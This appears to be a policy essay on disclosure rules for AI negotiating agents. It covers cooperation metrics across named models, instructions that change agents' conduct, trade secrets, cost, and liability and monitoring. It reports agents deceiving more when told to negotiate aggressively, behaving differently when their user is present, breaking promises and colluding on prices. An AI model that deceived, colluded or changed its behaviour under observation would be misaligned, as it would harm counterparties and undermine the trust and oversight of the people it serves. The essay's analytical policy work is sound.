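Researchers have not yet agreed on the basic terms. *Fig* (2026), which describes an automated way of drawing out behaviour in games between agents, defines "exploitation" as taking advantage of a loophole or unenforced rules. It is unclear whether this includes a supplier that learned to keep refusing a buyer's offers. Consensus on foundational questions of measurement is still one of the goals of the *Agentic AI* project, a collaboration between Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University.

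The numbers also depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's games, which mostly lasted ten rounds, but defected almost every time in CoopEval's one-round games. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models in 38 games, the nine largest models met only opponents with fixed strategies, generally once per condition, while the other 16 also played each other. The two groups' overall cooperation rates are therefore not strictly comparable, because a model that answers defection with defection will cooperate less among defectors.

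Separating the cooperation rates by the opponent's previous move removes much of this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 percent. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, cooperated more after defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent), so a counterparty could do well by defecting against it. Disclosures should also report the last round separately. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten.

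The immaturity of the tests is a good argument against pass marks, since a poor test could keep a sound agent off the market, but it is a weaker argument against reporting. Affonso found that the models had similar strategic skill but varied enormously in cooperation, a difference that a regulator would miss if it looked only at capability scores. The most cooperative models did not ask for less when they bargained, which is a reason to report bargaining separately.

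Some duties are already easy to score. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of an AI judge to check whether an agent met its obligations to the user it negotiates for. It also shows that an agent can reach an agreement without representing its user faithfully, so the share of successful deals would be a poor measure of whether it met those obligations.

A bad measure written into law could still do lasting damage, because developers would train their models to do well on it. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring the report but leaving the tests to a standards body that revises them regularly. Standards bodies are starting to take up the subject. According to Casper and Mindermann, the American standards agency NIST treats threats between agents as a separate area of risk, and a Chinese standards committee lists deadlock between conflicting agents among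 its categories.

### Instructions that outweigh the model

A developer's results would mean little if the deployer could reverse them with one sentence of instruction, and ContractSim's agents did become far more reliable when told not to breach first. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of negotiation in a game of conquest, found significantly more deception among agents instructed to negotiate aggressively. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that an agent's negotiating behaviour also changes when its user is present, which is why the example form records that no employee was present.

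The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o kept cooperating at a high rate even when researchers told it to be selfish, and Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 percent across models given the same basic instructions. Both the model and the instructions matter, and how much each matters seems to vary with the model and the task.

This objection defeats a rule that covers only developers, but it is much weaker against one that also covers the configured agent. Even under the broader rule, the manufacturer could rewrite the agent's instructions the day after filing. A regulator could require the manufacturer to keep dated copies of them and repeat part of the test after each change. Exempting minor edits would be risky, because GPT-4o stopped retaliating against defection when researchers changed only the wording of its instructions.

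### Help for exploiters

If the disclosure form were published, some suppliers would use it to find buyers they could pressure. The obvious reply is to show different parts of the form to different readers, as the example does. Suppliers learn that the agent keeps its promises, while only the manufacturer and the regulator learn that it gives in to large threats.

Technology could make the division finer. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a claim, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing its balance. A buying agent could similarly prove that a tester had certified that the agent keeps its promises, without revealing the transcripts. Hadfield and colleagues would place sensitive profile data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

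Restricted access will not keep every weakness secret, because owners of firm agents will want to advertise their firmness and suppliers can probe a buyer's agent during ordinary negotiations. A regulator could forbid everyone to publish concession rates, but this would also stop firm agents from deterring threats. Confidentiality mainly gives the manufacturer time to fix the problem before its suppliers find it.

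### Trade secrets and cost

The developer's trade secrets are easier to protect than the manufacturer's, because an evaluator can measure behaviour without seeing how the model works. The manufacturer's instructions may contain the highest price it will pay, but a tester does not need the real price. The tester can replace a limit of 50 cents a box with one of 80 cents, raise the simulated suppliers' prices in proportion, and measure much the same behaviour.

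Cost is a more serious problem for small deployers. Suppose each simulated negotiation costs $3 in model use. The 2,000 negotiations on the form would then cost $6,000, and repeating them after each of four model updates a year would add $24,000, not including the testers' pay. On the form's figures, the strongest exploiter takes 5 percent of order value more than an ordinary supplier does. A manufacturer that spends $2 million a year on packaging could therefore lose an extra $100,000, so the tests might pay for themselves. A manufacturer that spends $100,000 a year could lose only an extra $5,000, and it would be better off with a low spending limit and a person who approves the orders.

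A rule could therefore exempt deployers below a spending threshold and let them rely on the test results of the company that sold them the agent. Some agents would escape the requirement, including those of small buyers that all use the same product and so share the same weakness. The seller's filing should reveal that weakness, since the seller would test the product.

Developers may soon be paying outside testers anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Adding bargaining tests to an audit would cost a developer less than setting up a separate programme, although the auditors would first need people who know how to design those tests.

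### Liability, identification and monitoring as alternatives

Some critics would rather make companies pay for the harm their agents cause than require disclosure. Liability rewards good behaviour in situations that no test designer thought of, and it spares careful firms some paperwork. But it depends on tracing what happened. Srinivasan (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry, a software project, has published common conventions for recording an agent's actions and decisions, the kind of record that liability analysis would require. Reid and colleagues point out, however, that when agents from two companies interact, each company holds only its own logs, and the two sets may not fit together.

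Liability does nothing for a manufacturer whose agent wastes the manufacturer's own money, unless the manufacturer can blame the developer or seller. It also does little when an agent takes a few cents from each of thousands of customers, because none of them has much reason to sue. A filed disclosure form would help in the cases that do reach court, because a manufacturer whose own tests showed that its agent often broke promises could hardly claim to be surprised when it did.

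Agent identification has had support for some time. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* argued in 2025 for model registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting. An ID lets a supplier recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but gives it little information about a new one. The lines of the form meant for suppliers still depend on identification, because a supplier needs to know which agent it is dealing with to know which results apply. The regulator and the manufacturer can use their lines without an identification system.

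A technical guarantee such as escrow may be better than any disclosure for promises that software can enforce. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses devices that enforce commitments between agents, and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions.

Monitoring is the alternative most likely to do more than disclosure, at least against collusion. Sellers' agents may begin to match each other's prices only after they meet in a real market, and no test of a single agent would reveal this. Chan and colleagues favour information from deployment for a similar reason, though they call for more study of monitoring and logging before either is adopted, partly because of privacy risks. Monitoring is less useful against exploitation and threats because it often detects them only after the manufacturer has started to lose money. However, a regulator could use the logs to check whether an agent that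 kept 70 percent of its promises in the test keeps as large a share with real suppliers.
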